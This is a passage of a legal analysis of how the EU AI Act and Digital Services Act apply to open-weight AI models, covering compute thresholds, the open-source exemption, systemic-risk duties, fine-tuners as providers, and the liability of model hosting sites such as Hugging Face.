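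The position is less certain if the developer uploads only the fine-tuned weights, with a model card explaining that they rank CVs. The purpose is clearly high-risk, but the weights lack the other components of a working system. On a strict reading, the developer has supplied only a component, and whoever turns it into a working tool becomes the provider. A market surveillance authority might argue that the weights are effectively a system if they need only a few lines of standard code to work. The Act does not specify how complete a file must be to count as a system. The authority's argument is probably the best one for the view that a downloadable model could itself need certification, but it applies only to models published for a specific high-risk use.

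The software firm that builds its own tool on the bare model is clearly the provider, with the same duties as the developer of the ready-to-use tool. Its documentation must describe the language model and how the firm adapted it. The firm can test the finished tool for accuracy and bias on its own sample of applications, but it may know little about the original model's training data and will depend on the model's developer for that information. Employers who use the tool have separate duties as deployers and do not have to repeat the assessment.

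If the firm sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, the transitional rule lets it keep selling the same design without certification. The rule should also cover a tool that a developer uploads to a public repository before that date. Uncertified recruitment tools could therefore lawfully stay on hosting sites for years, as long as nobody significantly changes their design.

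## What general-purpose models need instead, and what open release removes

The Act's rules for general-purpose models are in Articles 51 to 56. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, does not require providers of these models to obtain official approval, a certificate or a CE marking before release. A company that uploads an open-weight language model needs certain documents and policies instead. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also assess and reduce the model's risks.

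The first premise of the argument therefore fails for models on their own, unless one of these duties works like certification in practice. A few might, including a voluntary code of practice that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance.

### Which models the duties cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. The Commission chose this threshold because training a model with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, including the weights) on a large amount of data typically takes that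 much computation.

These guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) reports that they were published that day, after a consultation draft in April. Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake. The July 2025 version appears to be current, although it predates the Omnibus and is out of date on one point about the code of practice. It is not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

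For many language models, a short formula estimates the operations:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose the language model in the CV-ranking example has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training it would have taken about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is 63 times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models but below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The table compares this model with two small models from the Commission's guidelines and with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024.

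| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below the general-purpose threshold |
| Small language model B | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| Model in the CV-ranking example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | General-purpose with systemic risk |

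Model B has less than a sixth of model A's parameters, yet only model B exceeds the threshold, because its developer trained it on far more text. A model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop can therefore make its developer subject to the Act.

The formula is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of its R1 model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter would give about 6 × 10^25 operations and put V3 in the systemic-risk class, but counting only those in use gives about 3.3 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

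Providers can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. For one model with a billion parameters, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts any method if, in the provider's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

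The number of training operations alone does not determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The same is true of a model that can only play chess or only sharpen images. An unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training fell below the threshold. Many of the specialised models on hosting sites are probably outside Articles 51 to 56.

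### What every provider must do

The provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training, testing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
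- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template;
- appoint a representative in the EU before release, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Under EU copyright law, rights holders can opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated analysis that developers run on large collections of text and images. The copyright policy must include ways to identify and comply with these opt-outs.

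The provider writes all these documents itself and does not need anyone's approval for them. The Commission can ask for the technical documentation later, and the provider must cooperate.

The representative comes closest to an outside check before release. Under Article 54, it must verify that the provider has written the technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A provider outside the EU needs a representative to lawfully place its model on the EU market, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

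Appointing a representative is very different from certification by a notified body. The provider chooses the representative, and Article 54 does not require the representative to have technical expertise or be independent. The representative does not have to test the model and issues no certificate. EU companies do not need a representative, which suggests that the requirement is not meant as a safety check.

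The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, including later fine-tuned versions. A company that publishes a base model, a chat version and several compressed versions in separate repositories therefore has one model to document. It has to keep that documentation up to date as the model changes.

Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" data when they cannot undo their past actions. They may also omit information about the training data that they lack or that would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must disclose and justify these omissions in the copyright policy and the public summary.

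A developer can also avoid the regime by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider. This could be a serious burden, because the company would have to document training it did not carry out.

### The open-source exemption

Open release removes three of the five duties. Article 53(2) exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy, publish a training summary, and cooperate with the authorities.

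The reasoning is that openness already supplies much of what the documents would contain. Recital 102 (reproduced in RGPD's *Recital 102*) associates open-source models with high transparency if their weights and information on their architecture and use are public. However, publishing weights does not necessarily reveal the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. The European Commission's *Recital 104* gives this as the reason for keeping the other two duties.

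The exemption has four conditions:

1. The developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution.
2. The weights and other parameters are public, together with information on the model's architecture and use.
3. The developer does not make money from access to the model.
4. The model is not a systemic-risk model.

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act does not define "open-source", which leaves the Commission some flexibility. The Commission has used that flexibility to define the licence condition in its guidelines. A provider loses the exemption if the licence leaves out any of the four freedoms. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may not forbid commercial use or require separate permission once a product has a certain number of users.

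The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. The Commission also expects technical instructions for building the model into a system. On a hosting site, this information would normally go in the model card, so a developer who uploads weights with an open licence but an empty card may not qualify for the open-source exemption. The developer does not have to publish the training code or data.

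The following table applies these conditions to some typical releases. All are general-purpose models below the systemic-risk class. Unless otherwise noted, the developer has published the required information and charges nothing.

| Release | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, a common open-source software licence | Yes | It grants all four freedoms, with terms such as keeping copyright notices. |
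| Apache 2.0, but no information on use | No | The developer has not met the publication condition. |
| Non-commercial or research-only licence | No | It restricts use. |
| Licence that requires very large companies to ask permission | No | The Commission rejects limits based on the number of users. |
| Licence that bans specific dangerous uses | Possibly | The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms. |
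| Apache 2.0, with optional paid support | Probably | The model remains free for people who do not buy support. |
| Apache 2.0, but users must buy support to get the model | No | Compulsory support is a way of charging for the model. |
| Public weights without a licence | No | The developer has not granted any of the freedoms. |

Meta's Llama licences do not qualify for the open-source exemption because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Very few companies are that large, but Meta loses the exemption no matter who downloads the model.

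Limits on particular uses are harder to judge. In one paragraph of its guidelines, the European Commission allows only those restrictions on use that secure attribution and sharing on the same terms. In another, it accepts safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target anyone. The second paragraph is more specific, so a ban on using a model to develop weapons would probably be acceptable, but a ban on use by the developer's competitors would not. BLOOM's licence, which restricts certain uses, might pass this test, although many people in the open-source community would not call it open source.

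The two articles do not mention money, but under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, a component loses the exemption if its developer monetises it, "including through the provision of technical support or other services". Read literally, this could include the ordinary business model of giving software away and selling help with it. The Commission's guidelines are more lenient and allow optional support, premium versions and extra tools as long as the model itself stays free and usable without them.

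A developer who lost the exemption for selling support could argue that a recital cannot add a condition to an article. The Commission could reply that the recital only explains what "free" means in "free and open-source licence". The Commission probably has the better argument where users have to pay to get the model. Its argument would be weaker against a developer who sells only optional help, but the guidelines already protect that developer.

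Sharing a model on an open repository is not monetisation in itself, but the Commission considers a model monetised if the developer offers it only on its own website and that site carries paid advertisements. A small developer that had to leave a public hosting site might therefore lose the exemption by moving the model to its own ad-funded website.

The other rule concerns personal data. A developer may verify downloaders' identities for security reasons, but requiring their email addresses for marketing would count as monetisation. Transactions between microenterprises are exempt from the condition on monetisation.

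Weights published without a licence most clearly fail to qualify for the open-source exemption. Visitors may be able to download the files, but the developer has not given them permission to modify or redistribute them. It is debatable whether copyright protects weights, but the exemption requires a licence either way. Models without a licence are common on Hugging Face, though many are probably too small or specialised to count as general-purpose.

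A developer that fails one of these tests has to write more documents and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative, but it does not have to get the model certified. Closed models do not need certification either, so the exemption cannot be why open models avoid it.

### Systemic-risk models

An open licence does not exempt the provider of a systemic-risk model from any obligation in Articles 53 and 54. If a developer outside the EU released a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B under Apache 2.0, the developer would still have to provide all the documentation and appoint an EU representative.

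The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. The notification may therefore be due months before release. It must include the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider estimated it.

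The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the class, and the Commission decides. Article 52 does not require the provider to wait for the decision before releasing the model, but the provider must meet the duties for systemic-risk models in the meantime. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

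Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must also:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security;
- record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

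Some of these duties fit open-weight models badly. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense before release but has little purpose afterwards. A provider cannot easily report incidents if it does not know who is running the model. Reducing risk is the hardest duty to meet, because users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and the provider cannot recall copies of the model.

This duty could in practice prevent the open release of some models. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, and that only monitoring through an API would keep this risk under control. Article 55 does not forbid publishing the weights, but a developer that published them would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk. The effect would be much like that of failing a certification test, except that the developer makes the first judgement itself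 and the Commission can object only by using its enforcement powers. Most open-weight models are not capable enough for the problem to arise.

Outsiders often have difficulty telling which open-weight models are in this class. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 60 billion parameters for each token passes 10^25 operations after about 28 trillion training tokens. But for systemic-risk models, the European Commission counts nearly all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities, including later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generated 100 examples and trained on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. An estimate from the published numbers of parameters and tokens may therefore be too low.

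The Commission also excludes some computation from the count, which helps developers of smaller open models. For example, when a developer distills a model by training it on the outputs of a more capable one, the computation used to train the more capable model does not count. A distilled model can therefore gain some of the abilities of a systemic-risk model while staying far below the threshold. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model if it became capable enough.

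Older models may stop being classed as models with systemic risk. The classification depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a level the Commission does not treat as fixed. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is almost four times the threshold, but by late 2026 the model is far behind the best ones, so Meta would have a good argument for removing it from the class. The Commission would not accept an argument based on safeguards, since a model with good safeguards still has the underlying risk. If Meta succeeded, it would have only the ordinary duties for the model, but the model's licence would still rule out the open-source exemption.

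The Commission can raise the threshold through a delegated act, and it must publish a list of systemic-risk models. Hosts and users should eventually be able to check the list to see which open-weight models are classified as systemic-risk.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Most people who upload modified models do not become providers. The European Commission considers someone who modifies another developer's model to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

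For the model in the CV-ranking example, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A firm that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens would use about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or one fifteen-thousandth of the original training. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware also falls far below the limit. Under the final Act, an ordinary LoRA fine-tune does not bring the duties of a model provider, although the article on technomancers.ai predicted in 2023 that each use of LoRA would require recertification.

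The limit can be much lower if the original developer publishes little about the model's training. When the person modifying the model cannot know or estimate the original computation, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Someone fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters would reach the lower limit after about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Developers who publish the size of their training data can therefore reduce the legal risk for people who modify their models.

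A fine-tuner who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new training data, and the copyright policy and training summary need to cover only that data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the fine-tuner has to notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for such models.

The one-third test is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little computation, yet it may increase the risk more than a long training run on harmless text. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that someone who removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model has significantly changed its systemic risk and is therefore a provider. That argument would fit the general principle in the guidelines, but it would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's assurance in its general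 FAQ that fine-tuners become providers only when they use more than a third of the original computation.

Hobbyists often merge several models by combining their weights. This takes almost no computation, so they would not become providers under the one-third test. But for the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, the Commission counts the training of all the merged models. Two models with 6.3 × 10^24 operations each would together exceed it. The Commission does not explain how the two rules fit together. A hobbyist who acts outside any commercial activity should not be a provider in either case.

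A large share of the modified language models on hosting sites therefore probably have no provider with separate duties under Articles 51 to 56. The original developer remains responsible for the original model.

### The code of practice and standards

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. The transparency chapter includes a form for technical documentation.

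To sign the code, a provider completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. The European Commission describes signing as a signal of intent to follow the code. Signatories to the safety chapter also send the AI Office a safety and security framework and a report on each model, as the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes.

Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that the code had 26 initial signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. Signatories that publish open-weight models include Mistral AI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. Anthropic and Amazon have also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

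Some of the most important developers of open-weight models are missing from the code's list of signatories. Meta refused to sign because it believes the code restricts innovation. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

Signing the code can be seen as a kind of certification. The Commission has officially found the code adequate and publishes the names of the signatories. When overseeing signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the code, and it may take this into account when it sets fines. Providers that do not sign have to report their own measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests that they compare these measures with the code point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*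 that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Article 53(4) adds to this impression by requiring providers that follow neither the code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". None of the other ordinary duties for general-purpose models involves assessment by an official. The Act does not require the provider to wait for this assessment before releasing the model, so it does not amount to approval. The provider's duties are also the same whether or not it has signed the code.

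The signature also lacks the main feature of a certificate, an examination of the product. The Commission assessed the code, not the companies or their models. A company can sign before it has trained a model, and its signature covers all its later models without naming any. For the first year, the AI Office did not expect signatories to have implemented every commitment. The code is better understood as an agreed method of compliance that makes supervision easier for both sides.

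The Omnibus made the code of practice slightly less like binding law. Previously, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. The European Commission's *Article 53* still refers to an "approved code of practice", which presumably now means one that the Commission has found adequate. The Commission can still impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

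Harmonised standards for general-purpose models should eventually replace the code. A provider that follows them will get a "presumption of conformity", which the code does not offer. The presumption works as it does for high-risk systems, except that it is not tied to a certificate or a CE marking. Private companies might then offer to certify models against the standards, and some customers might insist on it, but Articles 51 to 56 would not require a certificate for release.

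For now, someone looking at a model on a hosting site has little evidence of whether its provider complies. The signatory list covers companies rather than individual models, and providers give their technical documentation to the AI Office only on request. The training summary is the main document the public can check. If a newly released general-purpose model has no summary, its provider is probably breaking the law and could face a fine or an order to withdraw the model. But many models on the site do not need a summary, because they are too specialised, too small or only lightly modified, or because they came out before August 2025 and their providers still have time to publish one.

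## Whether a hosting site answers for the models it stores

The AI Act does not require a hosting site that only stores other people's weights to check whether they are certified, because the site is not the models' provider and the Act's distributor role does not cover models. A site that stores complete applications could have such a duty. From December 2027, a distributor of a high-risk system for a use in Annex III must check for the CE marking before supplying the system. This duty is the Act's best support for the argument's second premise, that a hosting site is answerable for uncertified models.

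The site also has obligations and protections under the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which covers online services that store or pass on other people's information.

### The uploader as provider

A site that hosts a model uploaded by someone else has neither developed the model nor placed it on the market under its own name, so it is not the provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository, and it treats the developer as the provider. The upload therefore triggers a provider's duties for the developer, not for the site.

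The Commission wants to assess each case, but its reading follows the Act's wording closely, and the alternative would be hard to apply. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, doubt that a platform could be a provider on the ground that it places a model on the market when that model is also available elsewhere. They add that a platform probably could not fulfil many of a provider's obligations. Hugging Face, for example, cannot summarise training data it has never seen.

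A site is the provider of models it develops itself. It may also be the provider of a jointly developed model if it coordinated the work, because the Commission usually regards the coordinator of a consortium as the provider. This could matter for Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of how hosting sites decide which models to allow, says that Hugging Face had an important role in organising the work on BLOOM.

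A site can also become a provider through what it does with other people's work:

- If it retrains a general-purpose model heavily enough to exceed the Commission's one-third limit, it is the provider of the modified model.
- If it builds a chatbot on someone else's model and offers it under its own name, it is the provider of the chatbot. The developer remains the provider of the model.
- If it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, it takes over the provider's duties under Article 25. The same happens if it substantially modifies such a system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose.

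A hosting site would therefore be responsible for the conformity assessment of an uploaded CV-ranking tool if it sold the tool under its own brand, but not if it left the tool in the uploader's repository under the uploader's name.

### The distributor's duty to check for the CE marking

Under Article 24, in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, a distributor (someone in the supply chain other than the provider or importer) must verify several things before supplying a high-risk system:

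- the system bears the CE marking;
- a copy of the EU declaration of conformity and instructions for use accompany it;
- the provider has given its name and contact address and has a quality management system.

If the distributor has reason to believe the system does not meet the Act's requirements, it must not supply the system until someone has corrected the problem. If it has already supplied the system, it must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure the provider or another responsible company does so. It must also cooperate with the authorities and show them, on request, what it has done. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million, or more for companies with a high turnover.

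If hosting sites are distributors, Article 24 comes close to the rule described in the argument. A site could not lawfully offer a new recruitment tool without a CE marking, even if the tool was free and worked well. The duty could also apply to American sites, because the final Act omits the draft's limit to distributors in the EU.

The rule would still cover only high-risk systems, so it would not affect spam filters or ordinary chatbots. It would also not apply to a general-purpose model on its own, because the definition of "distributor" mentions only AI systems. The same article's definitions of "provider" and "making available on the market" cover both systems and general-purpose models, so a court would probably treat the omission of models from the distributor definition as deliberate.

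#### Weights and interfaces

Article 24 applies to a downloadable model only if the file is already a system. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, Wernick and Meding (2026) examine this problem for researchers who publish on sites such as Hugging Face, and conclude that even a demonstration on a website can be a system because it adds an interface to the model. On this reading, researchers could reduce their legal risk by publishing only the weights.

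Wernick and Meding also warn that the line between a model and a system is uncertain, and that uploading a model to certain repositories could turn it into a system. They do not explain in detail how, but the features of hosting sites suggest one way. Gorwa and Veale describe "widgets" on Hugging Face that let visitors try a model on its repository page. An uploader might supply only the weights of a model that ranks CVs, and the site would then add the interface that makes it usable. An authority could argue that the site had completed the system and was no longer just storing a file. The site could weaken this argument by switching off the widget for models with a high-risk purpose.

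#### Storage as supply

To make a system available, a site must supply it "for distribution or use" on the EU market. A site seems to supply files in the ordinary sense, since people download them from its servers, often without any contact with the developer. This is consistent with the Commission's view that the uploader is the provider, because a distributor by definition supplies something that already has a provider.

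On a site such as Hugging Face, the uploader decides to publish a model, writes its description and sets its licence. The site does not choose the files or buy them for resale. Meyers and colleagues think a platform's role should depend partly on how far it supervises or selects its models, and that it would be strange to regulate a pure repository such as Hugging Face like a commercial platform. They list Google's Model Garden, with over 130 models, and Microsoft's Azure catalogue, with over 1,700, among the platforms of large technology companies. A company with a catalogue of that size could check the paperwork for each entry. Hugging Face could hardly do the same for its millions of repositories, many of which have no model card.

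#### Commercial activity

The Blue Guide is the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. As Wernick and Meding summarise it, supply must take place in a business-related context to count as commercial, which depends on factors such as how regular the supply is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supply by a charity or hobbyist does not count. Wernick and Meding prefer a broader reading that would include professional activity such as academic research.

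Most large hosting sites would meet either test. Hugging Face raised more than $200 million in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale report that it charged for computing power and for help running models. Free downloads attract users who may later buy these services, so the downloads are probably part of a commercial activity even when the uploader is a hobbyist.

If storing a model counts as supplying it, a hosting site could become an importer under the Act. Suppose a student in Canada uploads a recruitment tool for fun to a site run by a French company. The student has not placed the tool on the market, because the upload is not commercial, so the site may be the first to make it available commercially. The site would then fit the definition of an importer, which is someone in the EU who places on the market a system bearing the name of a person outside the EU. An importer must verify that the provider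 has carried out the conformity assessment, written the technical documentation and appointed a representative.

The site would have heavier duties for a student's hobby project than for a large company's product. The legislators probably did not want this result, which is a reason to read "supply" as excluding storage on behalf of others.

### The Digital Services Act's protection for hosts

Keller and Barata's *Digital Services Act* describes the law as providing both immunities and obligations, many of which depend on the type of service. A site that stores models at its users' request is a hosting service. If it also makes them available to the public, it is normally an online platform, with additional duties. The law applies to companies outside the EU if they have a substantial connection to the EU, such as many users there. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough.

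Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content that a user stored if the service does not know about the content, or if it quickly removes or blocks it after finding out. Gorwa and Veale explain that this knowledge must be specific, so a general awareness that some users break the law is not enough. A notice must be precise enough for a "diligent economic operator" to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal or factual examination.

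A site can lose this protection by taking an active role. In a 2011 case between L'Oréal and eBay, the Court of Justice held that a marketplace had such a role if it helped sellers promote their offers or present them better. However, the court decided in a 2021 case about YouTube that automatic indexing, a search function and personalised recommendations did not in themselves give a site specific knowledge of illegal uploads. A list of trending models is probably harmless for the same reason, while a page where the site's staff recommend particular recruitment tools would be riskier.

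Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects hosting sites from liability. A site that ignores a justified notice loses that protection, but it is liable only if another law makes it so. If the site is not a distributor, leaving an uncertified tool online does not breach Article 24 of the AI Act, though the site might still be liable under national rules on contributing to someone else's infringement.

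Article 8 of the Digital Services Act prohibits any general obligation on such services to monitor what they store or to look actively for illegal activity. This is a serious obstacle to treating hosts as distributors, because complying with Article 24 of the AI Act would require a site to examine every upload for high-risk systems and check each one for a CE marking. Writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, Gorwa and Veale predicted a "head-on collision" with the law on online intermediaries if the distributor role extended to marketplaces.

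The final AI Act seems to resolve most of this conflict in favour of the sites. Under Article 2(5), it does not affect the provisions on the liability of intermediaries in Chapter II of the Digital Services Act. This probably preserves the ban on general monitoring too, because the European Union placed the ban in that chapter, which is titled "Liability of providers of intermediary services". That placement counts against the argument that Article 24 can still apply to hosts because a duty to check products is not a rule about liability.

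A more limited duty might be compatible with Article 8. A site could, for example, ask uploaders whether their application is for recruitment and request the declaration of conformity only from those who say yes, without having to inspect every file. However, Article 24 does not describe such a procedure, and an uploader could avoid the request by answering falsely.

National governments have little room to create one themselves. The Digital Services Act states in recital 9 that member states should not add requirements on matters it covers, unless it expressly allows them to.

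### Whether an uncertified model is illegal content

The Digital Services Act uses a broad concept of illegal content, which under recital 12 covers information in any form that is itself illegal or relates to illegal activities, products or services. The recital's examples include "the sale of non-compliant or counterfeit products".

An uncertified recruitment tool that a company first releases in 2028 would probably meet this definition. The company would have broken the AI Act by placing the tool on the market without an assessment, and the page offering it would relate directly to that breach. The same should apply to a free download, since the AI Act also covers free supply.

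The case for illegality is weaker for a general-purpose model whose provider has not published a training summary. The provider has broken the law, but the AI Act does not make the weights themselves unlawful. Under Recital 12 of the Digital Services Act, an eyewitness video of a possible crime is not illegal content merely because it depicts an illegal act. Similarly, a model is arguably not illegal merely because its developer failed to publish a document about it. The case is somewhat stronger if a provider from outside the EU has not appointed a representative there, because it had to appoint one before releasing the model.

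A model can also be illegal because of what it contains. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its data. They compare such a model to a compressed file. If a simple prompt retrieves an illegal image or a copyrighted text, storing the model is much like storing the image or text. The comparison is weaker when a model combines facts from several sources or imitates an artist's style, because the output was not in the training data. Illegal material inside a model remains illegal even if the system built on it is certified and has a CE marking.

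The site must also be able to recognise the illegality. It can easily confirm that a tool lacks a CE marking, but it may not know whether the tool needs one. That depends on the tool's intended purpose, whether an exception for minor tasks applies and whether the supply is commercial. It also depends on whether the tool was on the market before December 2027 and, if so, whether its design has changed significantly since. The repository's log would show when the developer changed the files, but someone would still have to judge whether the changes were significant.

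A site could therefore act on a clear case, such as a company's new tool described on its card as selecting job applicants. In less clear cases, it could reasonably leave a tool online until an authority or court had examined it. A cautious site might remove the tool anyway, because it usually loses little by deleting one of several million repositories.

### Notices and the DeepSeek app

Article 16, reproduced in *Notice and action mechanisms*, requires hosting services to let any person or organisation report content they consider illegal. The service must provide an electronic form that is easy to find and use. A notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. It should normally also include the sender's name and email address, and a statement that the sender believes the notice is accurate.

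The site must then make a timely and careful decision, but it does not have to agree. A trade union, a rejected applicant or a competitor could report an uncertified recruitment tool. If the notice made the breach obvious, the site would have the knowledge that ends its protection under Article 6.

Public authorities can also use this route. On 27 June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16. Kamp had concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring German users' personal data to China, because the company had not shown that the data would have protection there equivalent to the EU's. In May, Kamp had asked DeepSeek to meet the legal requirements for these transfers, stop them or withdraw its apps from German app stores, but the company did not comply. Apple and Google then had to review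 the notice and decide for themselves whether to block the app.

The case shows that an official can treat a whole application as illegal content and turn to the company that distributes it when the developer does not cooperate. But it is a weak precedent for removing open models. The notice concerned data protection law, not the AI Act, and did not depend on whether the app was certified. It also did not cover the weights of DeepSeek's models, which people could download from Hugging Face. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek, so the commissioner's reason for reporting the app would not apply.

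### Official orders and marketplace checks

An official order carries more weight than a notice. Article 9 of the Digital Services Act sets common rules for orders from courts and authorities against specific illegal content. An order must name its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal and identify where it is. The site must tell the authority whether and when it complied. Article 9 does not itself grant the power to order a removal, which must come from another law, such as the rules on product-safety orders against websites.

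Articles 30 to 32 come closest to a certification check. They apply to online platforms where consumers can conclude contracts with traders, such as online shops with many independent sellers. These platforms have to:

- collect traders' names, contact details and registration numbers, and try to verify them before letting them sell;
- design their pages so that traders can show the information that EU law requires, including safety labels and markings;
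- make reasonable efforts to check, at random, whether official databases list the products as illegal;
- inform recent buyers if they learn that a product was illegal.

A paid AI application for consumers might need a CE marking, and the platform would have to let the trader display it. The platform would also have to make its best efforts to check that the trader had provided the required information, but it would not have to assess the application itself.

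Articles 30 to 32 have little effect on most open models. A hobbyist who shares a file is not a trader, and an employer who buys recruitment software is not a consumer. When Gorwa and Veale compared hosting sites in November 2023, Hugging Face had no tools for developers to earn money from their models. Civitai let users offer "bounties" for models they wanted, which is closer to a marketplace. But the articles exempt small companies, and Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees at the time.

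Most hosting sites are also well below the 45 million monthly EU users at which the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties begin. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Gorwa and Veale see the threshold as a weakness in the law because it counts only the site's own users, even though a few developers may download a model from a small site and build applications that affect far more people.

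### Hosts as regulatory access points

Hosting sites can matter to regulators even when they have few legal duties. Gorwa and Veale describe them as potential "regulatory access points", places where authorities and others can influence how people obtain and use models. Thousands of developers, some of them anonymous, publish through a small number of sites, so an official who cannot find a developer can still contact a site such as Hugging Face.

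In June 2022, the researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded a language model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had trained it on more than 130 million posts from an internet forum known for hate speech, and had used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with warnings but disabling the feature that let people try it in a browser. After further discussion, the company blocked access completely.

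In 2022 and 2023, Hugging Face also removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. One removed in 2023 apparently let users make a synthetic version of Xi's voice sing. The company cited the underlying software's licence, which prohibited political use. Gorwa and Veale criticise this decision because many countries would protect the model's output as satire. GitHub received a request from China in 2021 to remove similar software and apparently refused to remove it worldwide.

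In another case, the American recording industry demanded in October 2020 that GitHub take down youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. GitHub complied, but restored the program after public protests and legal advice. It then set up a $1 million fund to help developers defend themselves against similar demands.

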